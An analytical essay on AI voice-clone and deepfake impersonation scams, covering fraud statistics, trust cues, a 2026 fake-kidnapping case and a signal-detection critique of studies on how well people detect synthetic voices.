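# Trust cues in AI impersonation scams, and whether people can be retrained

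## How people decide who is calling them

In an AI impersonation scam, a criminal uses synthetic speech, images, video or text to pass as someone the target trusts. The criminal may pose as a particular person, such as the target's daughter or a company's finance chief, as an institution, such as a bank, or as an invented person, such as an online sweetheart whose messages a language model writes. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person and is made from a recording of them. Deepfake is a broader term for AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for recordings of something real. Security researchers call these scams vishing, short for voice phishing, when they happen over the telephone.

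Impersonation is much older than AI, which mainly made it easier to do well. People formed their habits of trust when a good imitation was hard to produce, and the practical question is whether they can now learn different ones.

### How much money is involved

The most cited count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime to the FBI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is roughly 2% of the complaints IC3 received in 2025 and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. IC3 had not tracked AI before, so there are no earlier figures to compare these with.

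Investment fraud took most of the money, about $632 million. Scammers there use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once, or to make videos of celebrities and chief executives endorsing a scheme. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment, accounted for about $30 million. The scam that many people picture first, a cloned voice of a relative in trouble, is a small item: victims of these "distress" calls reported losses of just over $5 million, well under 1% of the AI total. (People aged 60 and over lost about $352 million across all the AI-related types.)

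The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" whenever it refers to AI, without requiring proof that the criminal used any. Its figures can therefore include scams that didn't involve AI, such as when a father fooled by an ordinary actor blames a voice clone because he has read about them. They can also miss scams that did, because a victim who was fooled by a perfect clone may still think he heard a person and never mention AI. The FBI stresses the missed cases. It compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't establish it, since it would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The breakdown by type of crime also adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the headline totals.

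CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many victims never complain. Some are ashamed, and others do not yet know they were deceived. The $5 million figure for distress calls could be far too low, and complaint data cannot show by how much.

### Belief as the default

Most calls give people no reason to wonder who is on the line. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, the possibility of a lie does not even come to mind. Levine's favourite example comes from psychology experiments, where researchers often plant an assistant who poses as another volunteer, and the real volunteers almost never suspect it.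 *When to believe lies*, also by Levine, reports that people average 54% accuracy in experiments that ask them outright to sort lies from truths, where guessing would give 50%.

Defaulting to belief is sensible, in Levine's view, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would break down if everyone had to check every sentence. But it leaves people vulnerable to the rare caller who is lying. When Levine and Steve McCornack warned participants around 1990 that they might hear lies, the participants still leaned towards belief, though less strongly. Later work explained that such warnings do little for overall accuracy because suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel.

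Some evidence points the other way. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people judging news online rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones. I think Levine would say that the researcher had already triggered these participants' suspicion by asking them to judge. The disagreement is then about whether years of publicity about AI have also become a constant trigger.

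The best direct test here suggests that, at least by early 2025, people did not think less warmly of a sender just because AI might have written the message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from an imagined friend, colleague or stranger. They told some participants that the sender had written it, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing about AI. Those told nothing rated the sender just as warmly as those told that a human had written the message, although 46% of the whole sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The emails were hypothetical and nobody doubted who had sent them, so applying this result to scam calls is an extrapolation.

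### The cues attackers copy

A trust cue is a feature of a message or caller that people take as a reason to believe it. Economists use signalling theory to study why a cue deserves belief. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) applies the theory to AI and argues that a signal stays credible only while faking it would leave the sender worse off overall. If a new tool makes a signal as easy for dishonest senders to produce as for honest ones, it no longer separates them, whereas a tool that halves the effort for both preserves some of the difference. The paper's examples are effortful things like apologies, but the reasoning also applies to phone calls. A voice used to help identify a daughter because she sounds like herself without effort, while a stranger needed a rare talent to imitate her.

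*The Generative AI Paradox (2026)* describes the change as a cost collapse, in which prompts and ready-made services replace voice acting, video editing and skilled social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). The collapse has affected some cues more than others.

- A familiar voice: a mother answers and hears her son. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design (2026)* describes how a known voice can call up what the listener knows, expects and feels about its owner, so affection arrives along with recognition. Imitating a private individual once took a gifted mimic who had heard that person speak at length. Cloning software now needs only a short sample, from which, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust (2025)*, it captures accent, cadence and even breathing, and then speaks any text.
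- A familiar face: a saver watches a well-known chief executive recommend a fund. A convincing fake used to need footage, editors and probably a lookalike, and a video generator now does the job. The results are not always clean. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips, coughs and sneezes did not match the sound.
- Distress: a caller sobs that there has been a crash. Fraudsters have long acted this part, but they had to act it well, live, on every call. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) found that listeners trying to decide whether a scam call was human leaned on pauses, filler words and emotional expression. The synthetic voices often had all of these.
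- Authority: a caller gives a rank at the tax office and quotes a case number. The bluff used to depend on knowing the right titles, procedures and legal phrases, which favoured insiders and practised con artists. Chat generators produce that language on request, including emails in the manner of a particular company's chief executive.
- Urgency: an email warns that the account closes in 48 hours. This cue is the odd one out, since anybody could always say "hurry" for nothing. The effort lay in inventing a plausible reason and answering questions about it, and a language model can do both. Urgency is also the cue most likely to backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion (2026)*, a study of AI-written phishing emails tailored to their readers, 52.4% of the comments that took a side on urgency counted it in the email's favour and 47.6% against.
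- Several people agreeing: a clerk joins a video meeting in which four colleagues already support a payment. A criminal once had to recruit, pay and trust four accomplices. One operator with synthetic video can now fill the screen.
- An official-looking channel: a parcel notice arrives with the courier's logo. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 students and staff to judge 36 real and fraudulent emails. Most were wrong about three fakes with proper FedEx, Amazon and PayPal branding, and most also doubted two genuine emails that looked badly made. Good design and fluent prose took skill or money, and AI supplies them cheaply.
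- Rapport built over time: a text to a "wrong number" turns into weeks of friendly chat before anyone mentions an investment. This was the costliest cue of all, because it consumed human hours. The FBI says that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia staff such scams with trafficking victims. A language model provides the hours for almost nothing, and the participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models (2025)* trusted an AI texting partner more than a human one after seven days.

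Attackers rarely use one cue alone. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) sorts cues into five families (voice and face, institutional, contextual, social proof, and marks of a file's origin) and argues that a combination of cues persuades people when a single cue might not. The contextual family includes the name of a current project or a correct detail about someone's diary. Ashraf applies this descriptive scheme to a single fraud, and nobody has yet tested its predictions.

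### Ability and suspicion are different things

Researchers testing whether people can tell fake recordings from real ones need to look at the kinds of mistakes people make, as well as the number of correct answers. Suppose two listeners each hear 100 real clips and 100 fake ones. One labels 50 clips of each kind as fake. The other believes nearly everything and labels only 4 of each kind as fake. Both get 100 of the 200 right, and neither can tell the two kinds apart, but the first would reject 50 honest callers and the second would believe 96 impostors.

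Signal detection theory separates the two things. The hit rate is the share of fakes a person catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that person wrongly calls fake. Sensitivity, written d′ (say "d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. Both listeners above have a d′ of zero, because each one's hit rate equals the false alarm rate. Someone who caught 70 fakes at the price of 30 false alarms would score about 1.05. Response bias, or the criterion, is the other quantity: a person's general leaning towards "fake" or "real", whatever the clip. The first listener has none and the second has a strong one towards "real".

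Suppose a course on deepfakes turns the second listener into the first. The share of fakes caught rises from 4% to 50%, but the share of real callers accused rises by the same amount, so the listener is no better at telling real callers from fake ones. Levine's finding about warnings follows the same pattern. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a similar pattern among people who are more or less trusting by temperament, in whom trust changes the direction of errors without improving accuracy. How much false alarms matter in daily life depends on the base rate, the share of calls that are fake.

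In a study of scam-call voices, Bhatti and colleagues had 22 people judge 16 clips, half of them synthetic, and reported a d′ of about zero. That doesn't quite fit the average accuracy of 37.5%, which is worse than guessing and, with equal numbers of real and fake clips, implies a d′ somewhat below zero. The study had few listeners, and only two people recorded the real clips, so the safe conclusion is that these listeners could not tell real voices from synthetic ones. The synthetic voices were also stock voices, not clones of anyone the listeners knew.

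### What hurry does

Jones and colleagues also varied how much time participants had. Half had five minutes for all 36 emails, about eight seconds each, while the others worked at their own pace and took ten to fifteen minutes. The hurried group had a d′ of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for the others, a real but modest loss.

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, found a larger effect of time pressure. They gave 170 people in China short scenarios, some fraudulent and some legitimate, and limited half of them to roughly the average time the other half had taken. Mean d′ fell from 2.49 to 1.70. Judging by the separate results, these figures appear to be sums of the scores for two types of scam, so they can't be compared directly with those from the email study. The drop came from scams that threaten the target, for example with a frozen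 account. The time limit made no significant difference for scams that promise a windfall, perhaps because people find an unexpected prize suspicious even when they are rushed.

One explanation is that urgent wording takes up attention. The review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* reports that readers of phishing emails focus on the urgent part and neglect the source, grammar and spelling, though it also cites work that found no such effect. Ashraf adds that an attacker who sets a deadline, invokes a superior, demands secrecy and keeps the target on the line also removes the time and the channels for checking, which Ashraf calls decision compression.

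Both experiments probably understate the problem. Their participants knew that they were there to judge, so they had already been prompted to doubt. A target on a live call has to think of doubting, decide to check, and find a way to do it while someone is crying or giving orders. Neither study measured these steps, and the claim that people seldom check under pressure rests partly on inference from truth-default theory.

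### Three meanings of "retraining"

People who propose training the public against these scams may mean quite different things by it, and success at one is not evidence of success at another.

Perceptual training teaches people to spot fakes by ear or by eye. It works if it raises d′, so that people catch more fakes without accusing more real callers. Levine is sceptical of anything that relies on reading cues, because the signs of lying differ from one liar to the next and average out to very little across many speakers. But that research concerns human liars. Software might leave more regular traces, at least until the next version, so only experiments can settle whether the training works.

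A second approach teaches people to give a cue less weight, without trying to make them better at detecting fake voices. The target may still think "that is my son's voice" but learn to treat it as a reason to listen, not as proof. The FBI's advice to "Take a Beat" and resist pressure, which the Columbus Banner Press passes on to its readers, partly takes this approach. The danger, as in the invented example, is that a person who discounts every voice will also hang up on a son who really has crashed the car.

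Procedural training teaches people to take a fixed step however the caller sounds, such as hanging up and ringing back on a number they already have. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked (2026)*, an interview study of blind and low-vision people, one participant described fake family emergency calls to older people she knew. Her own family then agreed on code words for real emergencies. A code word is a crude version of what computer scientists call a proof of knowledge. In such a proof, according to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, a sincere person can always convince the other side and an impostor almost never can. A code word falls short of this if a relative is too panicked to remember it or a scammer has learned it.

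This approach fits best with Levine's view that people catch lies outside the laboratory by comparing what they hear with facts they can find out. It can protect someone whose d′ is zero, but that person has to interrupt a frightening call and follow the procedure when hurry makes that hardest. Ashraf expects attackers to adapt by answering the verification call themselves in a cloned voice, which is easiest when the target rings a number the caller supplied.

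## A fake kidnapping call: the familiar voice as proof of identity

On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a retired musician and actress in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown local number. A man told her he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then a woman came on the line, sobbing and apologising to her mother. Del Mastro had no doubt this was Sarah, her 37-year-old daughter. The man said Sarah had seen a cocaine deal and his boss in a Mexican drug cartel had told him to take her. He said he wanted $20,000.

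Del Mastro describes the next five and a half hours in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for the Senate Aging Committee hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). She left the house with the man still on the phone, mouthing to her husband, Paul Cicco, that somebody had kidnapped Sarah. The man had told her to keep the phone charged, because if they lost touch she would not see Sarah again. She sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart and texted him a photograph of the receipt. He claimed there was a problem with the transfer and told her to repeat it. She couldn't afford to, but she found another $500 in a second account and sent that from a Walgreens. She then locked her keys in the car, and when Cicco came to fetch her, he was drawn into the scam too and sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, the woman's voice returned briefly to say that she was sorry and loved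 her mother. A second, harsher man then threatened the family until Cicco sent the $1,200 they had left.

That brought the total to $5,400. The first man finally said that he had released Sarah at the entrance of another Walmart, and told Del Mastro to call her. Sarah answered from work, where she had been all day.

### What kept her on the phone

By Del Mastro's own account, the voice mattered most. On her fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, she writes that she might have sensed something was wrong if she had not heard her daughter twice. Before she heard the voice, she had only a stranger's word for an outlandish story.

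The distress in the voice made Del Mastro want to act at once, and it probably also led her to overlook anything odd about how it sounded. People in a panic don't sound like themselves, and nobody expects them to chat. The caller had also mentioned panic attacks before he put the voice on, so she expected to hear panic. It isn't known whether he had researched Sarah or guessed, but guessing panic attacks would fit almost any frightened person.

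The man created urgency with his orders, which Del Mastro recalled as "do this now, it has to happen now" (Quigley, 2026, *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*). He paired each deadline with a threat to kill or sell Sarah.

He also isolated her. Isolation removes chances to find out that a caller is lying, but it isn't a trust cue, since being alone gives nobody a reason to believe him. The man asked whether anyone was with her, forbade her to talk in the shops and made her leave the line open so that he could listen. Ashraf calls this "decision compression", a term that fits the call well.

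Del Mastro was not completely isolated, though. She texted receipts while the man was on the line, and she rang her husband about the car keys. She could presumably have reached Sarah too, if she had doubted the call and dared to try. "I didn't question it at all," she told Quigley. That fits Levine's truth-default theory. Knowing how to check a caller is of little use to people who don't suspect the call.

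### Whether the voice was a clone

Del Mastro infers that the caller used AI, but no police finding has confirmed it. On her fundraising page, she blames AI technology but says she has no idea how the man connected her with her daughter's voice. She didn't mention AI in her Senate testimony. Quigley's report presents the cloning as fact, but Leib (2026) calls it "suspected" in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, and the AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in *Incident 1505*. The police were still investigating in late October, when Arshad (2026) retold the case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*.

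It is reasonable to infer that the voice was cloned. Arshad cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. In a 2025 Consumer Reports assessment, four of six popular cloning products let researchers copy a voice from public recordings, and the only safeguard on consent was a box to tick. These findings show that a clone would have been easy to make, but they don't prove that the scammers used one, since a woman who could cry convincingly would also have been easy to find.

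*The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* tested whether listeners could spot human impersonators of famous people. They did better than chance, but when they had to decide from a single clip whether they were hearing the real celebrity, four of the twelve impersonators fooled most of them. The researchers suspect that it helped the impersonators to say the kind of thing the celebrity would say. Del Mastro was also comparing a short clip with her memory of a voice, and the words she heard ("Mom", "I'm so sorry") were what she would expect from a terrified daughter.

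Crying makes the comparison even harder. In *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, 100 adults learned to recognise one baby from its ordinary cries of discomfort and then heard cries of pain. They picked out the right baby 48.5% of the time, but they also accepted 30.8% of the cries from babies they had never heard. Adult screams do carry some information about identity. Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2019), in *Do human screams permit individual recognition?*, found that people could tell better than chance whether two screams came from the same person. Recognising a baby after hearing it cry ten times is very different from recognising a daughter of 37 years, so these results only suggest that a rough imitation, human or synthetic, is more likely to fool someone if it sobs than if it talks.

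If an accomplice did the sobbing, the case is weaker evidence about AI but even stronger evidence that it takes very little to make a frightened parent think they recognize a voice. If her complaint mentioned AI, the FBI would count it as AI-related whether or not AI produced the voice.

### How closely a clone matches its owner

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, measured how alike a real voice and its clone sound. They took recordings of 220 Americans reading sentences and answering questions, and cloned each voice from just two recordings. They used an instant-cloning service from ElevenLabs, whose tools were also used to make the fake Biden robocall of January 2024. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words, one after the other, and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some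 of the voices might be synthetic.

To make the pairs of different people hard to tell apart, the researchers used software to match each speaker with the most similar voice in the pool.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", median listener | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% | 86–100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 69–100% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% | 0–22% |

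The last row shows that listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything. The clones weren't flawless, since 59% of listeners accepted every genuine pair they heard but only 27% accepted every pair that included a clone.

These figures give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a recognised voice is, which depends on how much more often a listener thinks "that's her" when it is her than when it isn't. If the medians are treated as probabilities, that ratio is 100 to 11, or about nine, when the impostor is a person who happens to sound similar, and 100 to 83, or about 1.2, when the impostor has a clone. Suppose a mother thinks, before she hears any voice, that a kidnapping story is as likely to be true as false. Recognising her daughter's voice should raise that probability to about 90% if the only possible impostors are similar-sounding strangers, and to about 55% if every impostor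 has a clone. Before voice cloning, the ratio was probably higher than nine, since few criminals could find the closest match among 220 people.

A separate group of 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, after hearing two examples of each. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.7. They therefore had some ability to tell them apart, but a person relying on it would mistake about two in five clones for real voices and about one in three real voices for clones.

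Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest using open-ended questions to draw a suspicious caller into a longer conversation. In a small follow-up, 30 new listeners had a median accuracy of 57% on scripted clips, 77% on unscripted clips and 83% on clips that mixed the two, though the researchers couldn't separate the effects of length and script. The clones in these tests only repeated what the real speakers had said, so the results don't show how convincing a clone would be when answering questions live.

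The advice would have been hard to follow in Martinez anyway. The voice spoke for a few moments and, as Del Mastro told Quigley, "they just cut it off". When it came back, the man told her what she could say to it.

Listeners most often said they had listened for inflection, breathing and background noise. Noise didn't help, since its average level had no measurable effect on performance. The worst fifth of listeners reported relying on breathing as much as on inflection, while the best fifth reported making more use of the pace of speech. These self-reports are a weak basis for a course in spotting fakes. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in daily life, because the listeners in the study had only the voice to attend to.

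### Clones, invented voices and first impressions

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners had almost no ability to spot clones, whereas Barrington's listeners had at least a little. They compared 40 real speakers with clones of the same people, each made from about four minutes of recordings, and with 40 generic voices, which ElevenLabs' software invents for a chosen sex, age and accent. Every voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows. Fifty British listeners judged a mix of real and generic voices, another fifty judged a mix of real voices and clones, and a third fifty judged a mix of all three.

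The first group called 81% of the real voices human and 41% of the generic ones, a d′ of 1.30. In the second group the figures were 62% for real voices and 58% for clones, and the d′ of 0.10 was statistically no different from zero. In the third group, listeners called 72% of real voices, 70% of clones and 39% of generic voices human. (The d′ of 2.93 that Lavan and colleagues report for generic voices in this last experiment can't be squared with those percentages, which imply something nearer 0.9. The finding about clones doesn't depend on it.)

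Measured accuracy "varies dramatically from study to study", according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). One likely reason these listeners did worse than Barrington's is how the recordings were prepared. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all their clips, including the real ones, and regenerated any fake with an obvious fault. Barrington and colleagues left the real recordings much as they were. There were six clips in their study that every listener judged correctly, and all six were recordings of real people with mouth clicks, ums and audible noise.

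Convincing clones made listeners more likely to doubt real speakers. The first two experiments used the same 40 human recordings, but listeners accepted 81% of them as real when they were mixed with generic AI voices and only 62% when they were mixed with clones.

Before anyone mentioned AI, the first two groups had also rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, from 0 to 100. Generic voices scored 57.9 for trustworthiness against 53.8 for real ones, and 58.1 for dominance against 40.4. Clones also sounded more dominant than real voices, 49.4 against 44.0, but their small lead in trustworthiness could have been chance. So only the generic voices, which people found easiest to recognise as artificial, had a clear advantage in trust. That might help a scammer posing as a bank official, but it has little bearing on a call that imitates a sobbing daughter, because her mother isn't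 forming a first impression of the voice.

People also trust a voice slightly more when it resembles their own. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, recorded German volunteers and used software to turn each voice into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that can be compared between voices. In the experiment on trust, 93 people each rated the voices of about 100 strangers of their own gender. The closer a stranger's voiceprint was to the listener's, the more the listener liked and trusted the voice, especially among the closest matches. For the typical participant, the correlation was 0.15 for liking and 0.16 for trust, so similarity explained only 2 or 3% of the variation in the ratings. Average-sounding voices were no better liked than others and hardly more trusted.

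The voices were all real, so the result may not apply to clones. Jaggy and colleagues point out that close relatives often sound alike, so a clone of a daughter's voice might gain a little trust by resembling her mother's. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, claims more broadly in Arshad's article that people drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. A correlation of 0.16 is far too weak to explain why two people would empty their bank accounts. They must have been persuaded mainly by believing they recognised a particular person, which these ratings don't measure.

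### Strangers' ears and a mother's ears

The listeners in the cloning experiments did not know the speakers, so neither study shows that a clone would fool a parent. Barrington's listeners compared a voice with one they had first heard seconds earlier. A mother can compare a caller's voice with decades of her daughter's speech, including how she sounds when ill, joking or upset. Lavan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think a clone that fools strangers might fail with somebody who knows the speaker well.

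There is good evidence that people know intimate voices in great detail. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan, in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, recruited 16 couples who on average had been together for about five years and talked for 35 hours a week. Each participant had to recognise their partner from sounds as slight as "um" and from acoustically altered speech. They did far better with their partner's voice than with one they had just learned in the lab. They were also more cautious about saying "that's my partner", which would help against an impostor. But every voice in the study belonged to a real person, and nobody was trying to pass as the partner.

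Lavan and colleagues summarise a study that comes closer, in which people rated clones of voices they knew. Strangers found the clones warmer and more competent than the real recordings. People familiar with the voice rated a clone highly only to the extent that they thought it sounded like the person. They evidently noticed when a clone sounded wrong, but rating a voice's warmth is different from deciding whether to believe a caller.

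Other findings suggest that familiarity offers less protection. The review *Flexible voices* reports that listeners were close to chance at recognising people they knew speaking in falsetto, even with 15 seconds to listen. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* reports that filtering and disguise generally make familiar voices harder to recognise. These listeners failed to recognise someone they knew, which differs from Del Mastro's error of accepting the wrong person. But if people know from experience that a loved one can sound quite unlike herself, they have a reason to overlook a poor match, particularly when the voice is crying on a telephone.

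Studies of celebrity fakes partly test whether familiarity makes people easier to fool. CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family* gives preliminary results from Lancaster University, where 120 people correctly identified 63% of the AI-generated clips of Donald Trump but around 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, who has a much smaller following. One listener called the speaker an "idiot" and concluded that it must be the real Trump. The study used only two celebrities, so the gap could also reflect a better clone of Trump, since there is much more of his speech to copy. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) found a similar pattern with video, where recognising a face made viewers readier to answer "real". They accepted more fakes of well-known celebrities than of lesser-known ones, but they were also better at recognising genuine videos of the well-known ones, and their overall accuracy was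 slightly higher for that group (79.22% against 75.69%). The researchers acknowledge that the generators may have had more footage of famous people to learn from.

Knowing a celebrity's voice is very different from knowing a daughter's, and the Lancaster team intends to test family and friends next. Most parents would probably be better than strangers at catching a clone in an unhurried conversation. The evidence is too thin to say whether that holds for a few seconds of sobbing, and Martinez doesn't add to it, because nobody knows what Del Mastro heard.

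### What doubt alone would have changed

Even if Del Mastro had learned to treat a voice as weak evidence, and had put the chance that Sarah was in danger at one in a hundred, she might well have paid. She writes that she and her husband would have done "anything" for Sarah's return, and $5,400 is a small sum to risk when there is even a slight chance that a daughter's life depends on it. A parent who doubts the voice but can't find out whether the child is safe is still vulnerable to the scam, so the doubt has to lead to a check.

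Calling Sarah exposed the scam, but Del Mastro did so only when the caller told her to, after he had given up on getting more money. Advisers usually recommend a family code word, but one would have been hard to use here because the caller was listening to everything and controlling what she said to the voice. Quigley reports that Del Mastro's family has since begun sharing locations through their phones. That would have suited the situation better, since she could have checked a map silently and without the caller's cooperation. A shared location shows where a phone is, not who has it, but seeing Sarah's phone at her workplace would have been a strong reason to call her there.

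## A listening test run in 2021 and again in 2026

Del Mastro believed she had recognised a particular person. Most listening research tests something simpler, whether people can tell a recording of a human being from speech made by software. Perceptual training has to build on whatever ability people already have to do this. The largest study of this kind, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), used newer fakes to repeat the online guessing game reported in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021).

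### How the game works

A player hears one clip in English, can replay it as often as they like, and clicks to say whether it is fake or authentic. The game then shows the right answer and how a detection program classified the same clip. Players can stop whenever they want.

The game uses a real recording in half the rounds. In the other half, it picks a speech system through a weighted draw that favours the ones players find hard. A system that players catch 60% of the time comes up about three times as often as one they catch 90% of the time. The designers added the weighting because some fakes were too crude for the researchers to learn anything from them. In 2021, players caught one of them more than 99% of the time.

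The 2021 game had 472 players, who made 14,912 judgments of real and fake clips, with fakes from 13 systems. The 2026 game had 1,768 players, 35,532 judgments and fakes from 138 systems. Those 138 include older text-to-speech programs, voice conversion systems, which make one person's speech sound like another's, and commercial services. The page accompanying the data, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, lists ElevenLabs, Resemble AI and Cartesia among the services.

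Players in the 2026 game caught 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% caught in 2021. But they correctly accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift". They think people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust genuine speech. They suggest that the greater danger of deepfakes may be that people stop believing real recordings.

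### More doubt, but weaker hearing too

That reading takes the two percentages one at a time, as if the first measured hearing and the second measured trust. Signal detection theory uses both to work out each quantity. The false alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%, so sensitivity in the two years was:

2021: d′ = z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21

2026: d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

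Players had become worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart. The leaning towards one answer has a formula of its own,

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

where zero means no leaning and a negative number means a leaning towards "fake". It moved from 0.00 to −0.10, which is a small shift.

If players had been as good at telling fakes from real speech as in 2021 (d′ of 1.21) and had only grown more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes at the 2026 false-alarm rate of 35.9%. They caught 71%, so their ability had also declined. With that decline alone, and still favoring neither answer, they would have judged about 68% of each kind correctly. On that basis, the decline in ability accounts for about five points of the 8.6-point fall in accuracy on real speech, and extra suspicion accounts for the rest.

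These calculations are approximate because they use pooled rates, which combine players with different leanings and fakes of very different quality. They are still enough to reject the claim that players were no worse at hearing the difference. The "weaker hearing" is due to better fakes, not a decline in anyone's actual hearing.

### Different clips, different players

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the real recordings changed too. In 2021 they came from a 2019 collection used to test detection software. In 2026 they came from three other collections, one of which contains only recordings of a single woman reading aloud from non-fiction books. A stilted reading or a poor microphone can make a real person sound artificial, so some of the fall may be due to the recordings rather than the listeners. Playing the 2021 clips to the 2026 players would have settled this.

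Better fakes can also make people doubt real speech within a few minutes, without changing their general outlook. In Lavan's experiments, listeners accepted far fewer of the same real voices as real when the fakes mixed in with them were clones. Someone who hears convincing fakes has good reason to call a clip fake on weaker evidence. The 2026 players may have done this during the game and gone back to trusting their callers afterwards.

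The overall score on fakes stayed nearly constant, but players caught some kinds of fakes much more often than others. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, 65.9% of those from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text, and 75.4% of those from an older family of text-to-speech programs. If the false alarm rate is the same throughout, d′ against the commercial services, which are also easy for criminals to use, is about 0.65, roughly half the 2021 figure. Because the game keeps presenting the fakes that players miss, its average score depends on which fakes it plays as well as on the listeners, so 71% is not a reliable estimate of the share of fakes that people would catch elsewhere.

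Players also seem to have heard more fakes than the design intended. They were right on 71.2% of fakes, 64.1% of real clips and 68.7% of clips overall, which is possible only if about 65% of the clips were fake. The counts that Müller and Choong give for the hardest systems imply the same share. Since the game revealed the answer every time, players could have noticed that "fake" was usually right and chosen it more often for that reason, regardless of public distrust. The 2021 scores on real and fake clips are too close together to show whether that game had the same imbalance.

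The 2021 analysis also excluded players with fewer than ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis required only five. The average player made about 32 judgments in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so the 2021 results reflect more practice. In both years the players were volunteers who had found a deepfake game online, and some may have played in both.

In 2021, older players did worse and native English speakers did better. Neither pattern reappeared in 2026, when only self-rated computing experts stood out, by about four points. The age comparison covers only ages 18 to 49, so it doesn't show how the older people whom many scammers target would do.

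Müller works for both the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. Resemble's products belong to the two families that players found hardest to detect, a result that makes the company look good. I have no reason to think the tie affected the results, and the researchers have released every judgment so that others can check.

### Learning and leaving

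Players were right 67.0% of the time in the first five rounds. Those who played more than fifteen rounds were right 71.0% of the time from then on, and accuracy levelled off after about twenty rounds. Müller and Choong interpret this as learning from feedback.

Some of the gain may come from weaker players quitting. All 1,768 people contributed to the first five rounds, but only 136 were still playing at round 50. If half the players started at 60% and half at 74%, and nobody improved, the average would rise from 67% to 71% once the better players outnumbered the others by nearly four to one. Weaker players would have to quit at a much higher rate for that to happen, so departures probably don't explain the whole gain. The released data record each player's rounds in order, so anyone could check this by following the same people from start to finish.

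Müller and colleagues did something similar in 2021, looking only at people who had played at least twenty rounds. Accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the next ten, then stopped rising. Since the same people played both sets of rounds, quitting can't explain the gain. But the 2021 game used only 13 systems, so players soon heard the same ones again and could learn their quirks. With the 138 systems used in 2026, someone who plays twenty rounds will seldom hear one twice. The smaller gain in 2026 suggests that much of what people learn in such a game is how particular systems sound, and a scammer can switch systems.

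Feedback can also raise a player's score without making them better at telling real clips from fake ones. If about two-thirds of the clips were fake, a player who learned only to say "fake" more often would gain two or three points.

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people in English or Mandarin, using one speaker in each language and a speech system that was already dated. About half the participants judged twenty clips one at a time, without being told whether they were right. They caught 73.0% of the fakes and accepted 67.8% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 1.07 and a slight bias towards answering "fake". They did no better on the last clip than on the first, and neither replaying the clips nor taking longer helped.

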